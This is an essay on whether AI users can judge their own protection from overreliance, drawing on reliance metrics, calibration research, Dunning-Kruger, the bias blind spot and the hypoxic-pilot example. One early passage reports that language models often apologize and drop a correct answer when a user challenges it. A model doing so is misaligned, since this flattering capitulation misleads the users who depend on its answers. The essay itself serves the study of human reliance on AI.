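# Can users know whether they are protected from overreliance on AI?

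## What overreliance is and what protection from it would mean

Overreliance on AI means accepting a wrong output that one would have rejected after using one's own judgment or making a feasible check. Researchers studied similar failures in people taking advice from others, and in operators of automated machinery, well before chatbots existed. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have made overreliance common because they answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose and are sometimes wrong.

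*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that answers a question about a deadline with "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Suppose the notice gives the following Monday. The applicant reads a clear sentence that mentions an official source. She asks "Are you sure?", the assistant confirms the date, and she considers it checked. On Thursday night she drops the application because she can't finish it by Friday, and nobody ever tells her that she had until Monday.

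She was not unusually careless. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. But she checked the date by asking the system that had produced it, and she never saw the notice itself. Asking again is also a poor check when the first answer is right, because language models often apologize and abandon a right answer when a user challenges it, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*.

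Biswas and Lin looked for such exchanges in two large collections of real conversations. Of 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer, a group that would include the applicant's "Are you sure?" The assistants invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these answers and gave a web address in 1.33%. The logs do not show whether a check succeeded or whether the user looked anything up elsewhere.

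### Four outcomes and two ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance as what a person does with advice, regardless of how she feels about the adviser. She can distrust a system and still follow it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that overreliance is usually unintentional, so a person can overrely even if she sincerely intends to stay critical. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct output that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors in each case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give a strict version of this requirement, that a person follow the AI if and only if it is correct.

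| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

One objection to grading people this way is that it penalizes sensible decisions. Passi and colleagues take an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong, she counts as overreliant in the table even though she chose well. This objection is reasonable, and it is why overreliance should be defined by whether her own judgment or a feasible check would have caught the error. If neither could have, she was unlucky rather than overreliant. The applicant's case is different because she could have opened the notice.

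The table also leaves out what the user would have answered alone. Suppose she ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI. Perhaps the advice pulled her away from a right answer, or perhaps she would have made that mistake without any advice, and only in the former case did the advice mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person answer first, then show her the advice, then let her answer again. They set aside the cases in which the advice matches her first answer, because nobody can tell there whether she relied on the AI or on herself. From the rest they compute:

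- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that she corrected after right advice ÷ all her wrong first answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that she kept after wrong advice ÷ all her right first answers that met wrong advice.

(Passi and colleagues use "correct AI reliance" more broadly, and include cases in which the user was right to begin with, so figures under similar names are not always comparable.)

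For example, a user might answer 40 true-or-false questions and get 24 right on her own. The AI's advice agrees with her on 22 of the 40, and the measures of reliance exclude those. Of the other 18, she was wrong and the advice right on 10, and she was right and the advice wrong on 8. She corrects 4 of the 10, so her relative AI reliance is 40%, and keeps her answer on 6 of the 8, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. Her final score is 26 out of 40. A second user with the same first answers copies the advice every time. He corrects all 10 but switches to the wrong answer on all 8, so he also scores 26, even though he never resists wrong advice.

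This is why *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues against measuring reliance by final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies it reviewed reported. Trust ratings have the same defect, as does a count of how often people agree with the AI, since that count doesn't separate right advice from wrong.

The two ratios have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. Their 199 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Those who saw the advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 71.9% and a relative AI reliance of 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. This is doubtful, because people also kept a mistaken first answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right,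 almost exactly as often as they kept their first answer when the advice was wrong. They seem mostly to have been reluctant to change their minds. Someone who ignores every AI output will score 100% on relative self-reliance but get none of the help the system could have given.

### Confidence that fits and confidence that discriminates

Whether a user can know how she fares depends on how good her confidence is, which psychologists judge by two standards. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence over many answers is well calibrated if 75% of them are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. One common measure is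 the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means her confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

A person can have calibration without sensitivity, or the reverse. Someone who answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and says "70% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her find the 30 mistakes. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an example of the second case, a participant who says 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Her sensitivity is perfect, but if only 60 of her 100 answers are right, her average confidence is 99.6%, almost 40 points too high.

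Protection from overreliance involves both sensitivity and calibration. When the AI contradicts a user, she needs sensitivity to tell whether her own answer is a strong one or a guess. Calibration is the standard for general claims she makes about herself. For example, the claim "I would reject nine in ten of the AI's wrong answers" is calibrated if people who make it do reject nine in ten.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sensitivity, at least in AI models. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), engineers can often correct a model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores, whereas improving sensitivity typically requires changes to the model's design or training. Steyvers and Peters report that people can improve at both with training, and that feedback helps reduce miscalibration. A person whose confidence is 20 points too high can learn to subtract 20 if someone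 shows her the results.

### Accuracy, light use and resistance

Someone who says wrong AI answers are no danger to her may mean that she is accurate, that she relies on AI only a little, or that she would resist wrong advice, and only the last of these is protection from overreliance.

A user's accuracy can come entirely from the assistant. If she copies every answer from an assistant that is right 95% of the time, she will be right 95% of the time too, and her record will be evidence of the assistant's accuracy rather than of her own judgment.

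A person's claim to use AI lightly is weaker evidence of protection from overreliance than it sounds, partly because people are only moderately good at reporting their use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people relied on the AI too much, since it is reasonable to follow advice often when the advice is good. And a person who consults an assistant only twice a month may do so when she knows least about the subject and is least able to recognize a wrong answer.

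Epistemic resilience is how far a person's judgment holds up, or recovers, when the AI's advice is wrong. A user is resilient in a given kind of task if they would usually resist wrong advice if it came, and exposed otherwise. The same nurse may be resilient on drug doses and exposed on her pension. Relative self-reliance comes closest to measuring resilience in the laboratory, but it covers only cases in which a person already had the right answer. It would not cover the applicant, because she had no prior view of the deadline. Opening the notice would have protected her.

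### What ordinary use does not reveal

To estimate how well she resists overreliance, a user would have to know which of the outputs she received were wrong and what she would have concluded without them. She seldom learns either from daily use.

Most AI errors aren't marked, so a user remembers the ones she caught and can't tell how many she missed. If she has caught nine, there may have been ten or ninety in total. Some errors become obvious without any effort, as when a program fails to run, but a program that runs well can still contain a security hole. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the consequences of advice and planning may take days or weeks to unfold. By then, a bad result has many possible causes. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing court decisions that an AI system had invented, found out because a federal court sanctioned them, but few emails, essays or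 holiday plans are read that closely.

A user's own suspicion is poor protection. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another went by gut instinct. This approach catches clumsy errors but misses fluent ones, and users don't find out about the errors they miss. Passi and colleagues describe how users often judge an output's accuracy by its fluency, length and speed. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which analyzed conversations with the company's assistant Claude, found a similar pattern. When Claude produced a finished piece of work, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. These differences are small, and some users may have tested the work outside the chat.

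Checking more would help users only if they checked the answers that were wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether people clicked links or searched the web while working with a language model. If they saw no display of the model's uncertainty, they did not check significantly more when the model was wrong than when it was right, but with some displays they did.

Users can also mistake a check for an independent one. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) often checked answers from Microsoft's Copilot with the same search engines they believed it had used to produce them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI system that gave one assessment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications. The system was right 75% of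 the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was correct. Participants who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more often.

The other thing missing is the answer the user would have reached alone, which any measure of reliance needs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prediction from before she sees the AI's, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In ordinary use, people ask before they have formed a view, and afterwards they cannot reliably reconstruct what they would have thought. A long conversation makes this harder because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, the system also influences how the problem is framed and worded, and there is no single moment at which the user accepts or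 rejects anything. Experimenters avoid both difficulties by recording a first answer and then giving advice they know to be wrong.

Better systems will not restore the feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as AI improves, because the outputs grow more convincing. Errors also become rarer. If a system errs once in 200 answers, a user who asks it ten questions a day will get a wrong answer about every twenty days, with no indication of which day it was.

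People who accept all this can still disagree about what a user should conclude. One view is that careful users can judge for themselves, because a person who knows her subject, checks what matters and keeps track of her mistakes has enough evidence. Another is that self-assessment cannot settle the question, because she would grade herself with the same judgment that lets wrong answers through. A third is that only an outside test could settle it, and only if its scores are stable and predict what people do in real use. The most cautious view is that a user who cannot tell whether she is protected should act as if she is not until she has evidence that she is. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) had a similar working rule, which was to assume that an output was wrong until they had checked it.

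## The case that careful users can judge for themselves

To judge for themselves, careful users need a sense of when they are right that is somewhat reliable, even if fallible, and that they can improve with practice. There is evidence that people can meet both conditions in some settings. There is also a philosophical argument that everyone has to trust their own judgment to some extent.

### Why some self-trust is unavoidable

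The philosopher Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, starts from the observation that people could hardly live normally without trusting their own minds. A user who wants proof that her judgment is reliable before she relies on it might reread her old work, test her memory or work out how often she has been wrong. But she would need her eyesight, memory and reasoning to do this, so she would be assuming part of what she wanted to prove. Foley's best-known example is Descartes, who argued that God exists and would not let him be mistaken about things he could not doubt. That argument could reassure Descartes only if his reasoning was already sound. In the book's *Conclusion*, Foley (2001) writes that all inquiry therefore requires a "significant leap of intellectual faith in ourselves", which more inquiry cannot remove.

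If this is right, lacking a guarantee of her own reliability doesn't make a user unreasonable, since nobody has one. The alternatives to trusting her own judgment also depend on it. If she takes an outside test, she has to judge whether the test is any good and whether the result applies to her. If she decides to distrust herself, she has to trust the reasoning behind that decision.

Foley rejects the stronger claim, made by some philosophers, that doubting one's own faculties is incoherent because the doubter is using them. A skeptic can assume for the sake of argument that her faculties are reliable, and then find that careful use of them produces evidence against them. In the same way, a user can read experiments on people like her, reason about them soundly, and coherently conclude that she is probably bad at spotting wrong answers in fluent prose. However, the bias blind spot (people's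 tendency to see biases more readily in others than in themselves) may stop her from drawing that conclusion.

So the argument supports trusting oneself in general, but it doesn't show that anyone has a particular skill. A driver who trusts her eyes all day can still accept that she misjudges distances at night. By Foley's standard, a person is rational if her opinions would survive her own harshest criticism. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, he grants that even a brain in a vat with "massively unreliable" opinions could meet this standard. Whether a given user resists wrong advice is an empirical question, and anyone who says she can answer it herself needs evidence that people can learn such things about themselves.

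### What weather forecasters can do

The best evidence that people can learn to judge their own accuracy comes from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began including probabilities in its public rain forecasts nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded from several American programs that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

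*Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports an earlier experiment with four experienced forecasters in Denver. Two of them gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low, and a wider range that they thought had a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the narrower range 45% of the time and the wider one 73% of the time.

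The other two forecasters did worse. Murphy and Winkler fixed the width of the range and asked them how likely the temperature was to fall inside it. For ranges of 5 degrees Fahrenheit, they said 60% on average, but the temperature fell inside 46% of the time. For ranges of 9 degrees, they said 80%, and it fell inside 66% of the time. With two people in each group, this may only mean that one pair were better forecasters. But if the way of asking made the difference, people with the same expertise can be well calibrated on one question and overconfident on a closely related one.

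Murphy and Winkler credited the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology, because the people who had been much more overconfident in other experiments mostly weren't experts in the subjects they were asked about. They listed the use of feedback among the topics that still needed study, so their results don't prove that feedback was the cause. But forecasters do get unusually good feedback. A forecaster gives a probability for a clearly defined event, learns from an instrument within a day or two what happened, and makes the same kind of forecast on her next shift.

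Some AI users get frequent, quick feedback on their judgment. A programmer who asks for small functions and tests each one finds out within minutes whether the code does what she wanted, and she may do this dozens of times a week in a language she knows well. Someone who asks for legal advice one day and travel advice the next has much less to learn from, because her questions keep changing, she rarely writes down how sure she was, and she may never find out the right answer. Even for the programmer, a company can replace the model she uses, and the new one may make different kinds of mistakes, a difficulty forecasters don't have with the weather.

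Weather forecasters also had a machine adviser, and Murphy and Winkler tested its influence. They asked nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle for the probability of rain before and after seeing a computer-generated forecast. In Great Falls, the computer was slightly more accurate than the forecasters, who improved a little after seeing its forecast. In Seattle, it was less accurate, and the forecasters got a little worse. The forecasters don't seem to have given the computer much weight. In Seattle, their average probability rose only from 34.9% to 35.1%, although the computer's average was 42.8%. Murphy and Winkler warned that the experiment probably understates the computer's usual influence, because the forecasters saw its output only after looking at all their other information.

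These changes are too small to settle much, but they show how seeing advice affects a person's judgment, which is what an AI user needs to know about herself. A forecaster couldn't have learned this from her record of rain forecasts alone, however good it was.

### Confidence after practicing with an assistant

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that working with AI destroys a person's sense of what she knows. In its experiment, run in August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practiced ten problems in fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test without help. One group practiced without AI and another with an AI assistant. A third group had the assistant and feedback on how they were using it, a fourth had the assistant and earned more points if they asked it for less help, and a fifth had the assistant with both the feedback and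 the points scheme. The assistant gave hints by default and a full answer only on request.

The feedback was a short note after each problem, describing what the participant had asked for, what that meant for her practice, and something to notice about her understanding on the next problem. It did not tell her to ask for less. The odds of requesting a full answer were about half as high for participants who received these notes as for those who didn't (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00), and the share of problems on which they requested one was about 5 percentage points lower. They also scored about 5 points higher on the test than the other AI users, which brought them level with the people who had practiced without AI. The points scheme had no significant effect on either outcome.

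The notes seem to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for one full answer after another. Similar shares of participants asked for at least one full answer with and without the notes. But after asking for one, participants without notes asked for the next one too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for participants with notes. This gives some support to the idea that users can look after themselves, since people changed their behavior after seeing it described, without being told to.

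Maier and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each test answer. They measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. It averaged 0.75 for people who had practiced without AI and 0.70 for those who had only the assistant. It was above chance in all five groups, and the differences between groups were not significant. Participants also underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 questions out of six without AI and by 0.53 with the assistant alone. These results contrast with experiments in which AI made people more confident.

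These numbers support only limited conclusions. The sensitivity figures cover only 401 of the 704 participants, because the measure is undefined for someone who got every question right or every question wrong. Six questions are also too few to assess any one person reliably, so a participant couldn't infer from the group average that her own confidence was informative. And participants gave their ratings while working alone, after the assistant was gone.

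With the feedback, people used the assistant differently but did not become noticeably better judges of their own answers. The feedback had no significant effect on sensitivity or on how well they predicted their scores.

The experiment also did not test whether people would resist wrong advice. Knowing which of one's answers are right helps with this but isn't enough. Two users might each be 90% sure of a right answer, but when the assistant contradicts them with a fluent explanation, one might keep her answer while the other gives it up. Their earlier confidence ratings would not have predicted which of them would give in.

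### Confidence and the handling of advice

There is some evidence that people who are confident in their own abilities are more careful with AI. Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey covered 319 knowledge workers and 936 occasions when they used generative AI at work. Koch (2026) reports in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that workers who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities more actively evaluated and steered its output.

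Maier and colleagues found a similar pattern in participants' behavior. Before starting, participants rated their confidence that they could do the problems without AI on a five-point scale. With each extra point, the odds of requesting a full answer fell by about two thirds. Confident participants also did better on the test, so their confidence reflected skill. This is partly unsurprising, since people who are good at fractions need less help with them.

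The survey is weaker evidence because it relies on self-reports. People who think highly of their abilities may also think highly of their diligence, so the two answers could be correlated even if these people checked no more than anyone else.

Koch expects users to judge themselves more reliably when they draw on knowledge of the subject, outside feedback or deliberate reflection than when they draw on how fluent the AI's output is. This is plausible, but Koch offers it as a model for others to test. A user would also have to know where her confidence came from, but an answer she understands can feel much like one that merely reads well.

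*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better-calibrated people handle advice better. Participants read short profiles and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study measured calibration by grouping each participant's answers by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to larger groups. For example, someone who is 90% confident in ten answers and gets seven right has a gap of 20 points. If she is also 60% confident in ten others and gets six right, the gap for that group is zero, and her overall calibration error is 10 points.

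In the first of three studies, 94 people made these guesses with advice from an AI model. Those with larger calibration errors tended to show more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34).

The second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of improving calibration. Some participants had to think of reasons why they might be wrong, some placed small bets on their answers, and some first did a practice session that showed them the right answer after each guess and then a summary of how their confidence compared with their results. Thinking of reasons and practising both reduced calibration error compared with a control group, and betting did not. This is encouraging for careful users, because one short session with quick feedback was enough to help. But the control group, which had the worst calibration, rated its confidence as more appropriate than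 the two improved groups rated theirs. So a user's feeling that her confidence is about right is poor evidence that it is, especially if she has never seen her results.

In the third study, 117 people made the guesses with an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half of them went through the feedback session first. The session reduced under-reliance and raised final accuracy, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This is sensible in general, and they made fewer errors than untrained participants when the AI's confidence matched its correctness. But they made more errors when the AI was right with low confidence, and also when it was wrong with high confidence, which is when users most need to resist its answer.

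The feedback session may have reduced over-reliance without the study detecting it. The AI was wrong on only five of the 20 cases, which makes a small improvement hard to detect. The measure of over-reliance also counted everyone who ended up wrong after wrong advice, including people who would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy may have improved because the session gave people 20 extra practice cases with answers, which could have made them better at guessing incomes.

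A careful user could run a version of this session on herself. She would write down her answer and her confidence before asking the assistant, then look up the correct answer. This would teach her a lot about her own accuracy. To learn how she responds to wrong advice, she would need cases in which she was right and the assistant was wrong, and these are scarce. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of her questions and she would have been right on 60% of those, she has to check 1,000 questions to collect 30 such cases. If she kept her answer in 24 of the 30, she could estimate that she resists wrong advice 80% of the time, give or take about 14 percentage points.

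## The case that self-assessment cannot settle the question

Few people will check a thousand answers to find thirty useful cases, so most users who say they would notice a wrong answer are relying on an impression. The case against self-assessment is that this impression would be much the same whether or not it was true.

### Checking one's judgment with the same judgment

A user who checks the answers she accepted for mistakes has only the judgment she used to accept them. If she didn't know enough to see a mistake the first time, she will often miss it the second time too. The wrong answer then looks correct to her, just as a right answer would look correct to a resilient user who checked it.

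For example, two tenants ask an assistant whether their leases let them leave early. It tells both yes, and each reads the relevant clause and agrees. One lease does allow it. The other contains an exception that the tenant, who isn't used to legal drafting, misses on both readings. Both tenants feel sure, and the second has no sign that she is wrong.

The argument has limits. People sometimes catch their own mistakes on a second look, and in some tasks seeing a mistake takes less skill than avoiding one. A bad golfer, for example, can see where the ball went. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, restrict their version of the argument to fields such as grammar and logic, in which knowing the rules is most of the skill. They also think people rarely overrate themselves at tasks they have no idea how to begin, such as translating Slovenian proverbs. So the argument applies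 better to a summary of a contract or an explanation of a diagnosis than to a program that either runs or doesn't.

### How little the feeling shows

Even if exposed and resilient users often feel the same, feeling protected could still be some evidence of being protected. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. Suppose half of all users are resilient in a certain kind of task, 90% of resilient users feel protected, and 80% of exposed users feel protected too. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any study. The probability that someone who feels protected is resilient is then:

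(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, half are resilient to overreliance and half are exposed to it, and 450 of the resilient users and 400 of the exposed users feel protected. A user who feels protected therefore has a 53% chance of being resilient, so she has learned almost nothing, since her chance was already 50%. If only 20% of users were resilient, the same feeling would raise her chance to just 22%.

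Feeling unprotected would be better evidence than feeling protected. On the same figures, 50 resilient and 100 exposed users feel unprotected, so someone who feels that way has a 33% chance of being resilient. Feeling unprotected therefore lowers the estimate by 17 percentage points, whereas feeling protected raises it by only three. A user who feels protected can't strengthen her evidence by noticing the same feeling every morning, because it comes from the same source each time.

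The result depends mostly on how many exposed users feel protected. If only 30% of them did, the feeling would be useful evidence, raising the probability that a user is protected from 50% to 75%. Someone who believes that careful users can judge for themselves could therefore accept the formula and reject the 80% figure. Psychologists have studied similar questions, such as how people who lack a skill rate themselves and whether people notice their own biases.

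### Skill and the ability to judge it

Kruger and Dunning ran four experiments with 45 to 140 Cornell undergraduates in each. The students took a test of humor, logic or grammar and then estimated how well they had done compared with their peers. Across the experiments, students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but put their scores or ability at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained this pattern, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, by arguing that people need much the same knowledge to recognize a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack it make mistakes and also fail to see them.

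They tested this explanation in two ways. A few weeks after the grammar test, they asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to grade five other students' tests. The grades the top students gave tracked the real scores more closely, with an average correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Both groups then looked at their own tests again. The top students raised their estimates of their rank, which had been too low. The bottom students didn't lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work than their own.

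The other test used ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. The 37 students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of the 140 participants a short lesson in solving the puzzles, while the others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Bottom-quarter students who had taken the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately and lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0. Those who hadn't taken it marked 3.5 accurately and raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

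This suggests that a user can't count on protecting herself by reading the AI's answers twice. Going over their work again made the untrained students more confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

### The statistical objection

Much of the pattern Kruger and Dunning found might arise even if skill had no effect on self-knowledge. If every student guessed that she was at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overrate themselves by 52.5 points on average. The top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, would underrate themselves by 22.5. A chart of these guesses would look much like Kruger and Dunning's.

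Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people with extreme values on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so the students with the lowest scores will usually have less extreme estimates. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone should make the best students about as wrong as the worst, but that the worst were nearly four times as far off.

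Most people rate themselves above average, whatever their skill. This better-than-average effect pushes everyone's estimate up, which makes the error larger at the bottom and smaller at the top. An essay in Scientific American notes that the lowest-scoring students thought they had beaten 62% of the others, and the highest-scoring students thought they had beaten only slightly more, 68%. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* objects to the Dunning-Kruger chart because it compares people's scores with a gap that is partly made up of those same scores.

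Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested the effect with methods meant to avoid these problems. They asked 929 members of the general public to estimate their own intelligence, then gave them a standard reasoning test. If people of low ability were worse at judging themselves, their estimates should have been more scattered, or the line relating estimates to scores should have curved. The researchers found no significant sign of either. They concluded that the effect may be real for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier work suggested.

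Regression to the mean can't explain the effect of the logic lesson. Kruger and Dunning chose at random which students took it, and only those students lowered their estimates of their own performance. The result shows that people sometimes need knowledge of a subject to grade their own answers in it, but not that the least skilled are unusually deluded about their ability.

The weak link between self-estimates and scores also holds up, and it matters more for AI users. On the first logic test, the correlations between students' scores and their three estimates of how good they were ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. On other tests, the correlation with students' estimates of the number they got right was as high as 0.54, so they did know something about their performance. But a student who said she had beaten about two thirds of her class could easily have been near the top or the bottom of it. The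 Bayes example has the same problem, since the feeling was nearly as common among exposed users as among resilient ones.

The objection also removes the reassurance that the original effect offered able people. If self-estimates are about equally scattered at every level of ability, a clever user has no special reason to trust hers. Koch notes that the link between skill and overestimation weakens further when people work with a language model.

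### Seeing bias in other people

Being swayed by wrong advice is more like having a bias than lacking a skill, and people are poor at seeing their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. The gap was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates (5.05 and 5.85). Travelers at San Francisco's airport also thought they were less biased than the other people there that day.

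People said they were about as prone as their peers to procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long their work will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit these faults because they notice them, for instance when they miss a deadline. In the airport survey, travelers claimed to be less prone than others to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but claimed almost no advantage on biases that people usually notice. The hard-to-notice biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity could explain part of the difference. Overreliance on AI is probably hard to notice too, since users never discover most of the wrong answers they accept.

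In another experiment, Pronin and colleagues told people about a bias right after they had probably shown it. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves this way, and said how they would score on an accurate, objective measure. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said they would score less favorably than they had rated themselves. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and 13% of the 79 said they had been too modest.

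Some of these students must have been right, since some people are better than average. If about half of the 91 were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong, and no more than 19 of those admitted it. So at least 14 students kept a mistaken view of themselves after reading a description of the mistake. A user who reads about overreliance may do the same.

Pronin and colleagues' last experiment made it easier to see who was biased. They gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and randomly chose which student in each pair would get a high score. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than the other student did. Students in those pairs then rated how much the scores had influenced their own view of the test and their partner's. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 on average and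 the influence on themselves at 3.57. The difference is modest, and it wasn't statistically significant on a second question about a "self-protective" tendency.

In two studies of classic reasoning errors, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that higher cognitive ability did not shrink the bias blind spot. If anything, people of higher ability had a slightly larger one. People without the blind spot were also no better at avoiding the errors, so a user who admits she may be biased can't infer from that admission that she is resilient.

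### Getting used to being impaired

Sleep loss gives a closer parallel to a user who gradually becomes less critical without noticing. In one experiment, researchers limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights and kept others awake for three nights in a row. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance on mental tasks kept worsening over the two weeks, until the impairment matched that caused by up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of how sleepy they felt rose at first, then hardly changed, and did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers concluded that these people were largely unaware of how impaired they had become.

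The participants rated their sleepiness, not their performance, and someone could feel only a little tired and still realize that she was making mistakes. Other experiments found a smaller gap between how people felt and how they performed. In one, feelings and performance worsened together, and the feelings tended to change a day earlier. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) followed 66 volunteers for a week. Performance got steadily worse with three hours in bed a night, but with five or seven hours, response speed fell and then leveled off, much as sleepiness ratings leveled off in the longer experiment.

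People also differ in how much sleep loss affects them. In *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) found that these differences are stable, like a trait. So a person who says she is fine on six hours of sleep may be right. But if felt sleepiness levels off while performance is still falling, feeling fine is poor evidence that she is less affected than most.

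A user's relationship with an assistant could follow the same course. She might check nearly everything in the first week and less each week after that, and by the sixth month her new habits would feel normal. But sleep loss impairs the brain directly, and using an assistant may not impair anything, so the experiment shows only that people can lose track of a slow decline in themselves. None of this research measured how many exposed AI users feel protected, but it does make the 80% in the Bayes example plausible, because in several quite different areas most people who were doing badly, or showing a bias, did not think they were.

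### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Philosophers have asked what a person should believe when she learns that her reasoning may be impaired. They call this higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she has handled her other evidence. In a standard example, which Adam Elga introduced and David Christensen took up, a pilot flying alone works out from the fuel gauge and the distance that she can reach an airport farther away than the one she had planned on. Then she sees that she is high enough for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can badly impair reasoning while leaving people feeling fine. She rechecks the calculation, and it still looks right.

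The risk that she is hypoxic matters a great deal even if her arithmetic happens to be perfect. Suppose, again for illustration, that she has a one in two chance of being hypoxic, and that her calculations are right 99% of the time when she has enough oxygen and 50% of the time when she doesn't. Her calculation is then about 75% likely to be right, and few pilots would risk their lives on those odds.

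Christensen argues that the pilot must set her fuel calculation aside when she judges how far to trust it. Otherwise, she could reason that there is enough fuel, so her calculation was correct, so she is probably not hypoxic. This would be a bad argument even if every step were true, because she would be using the calculation as evidence of its own reliability. An AI user makes the same mistake if she counts every answer she accepted as one she judged correctly, and concludes from her excellent record that she is good at judging answers.

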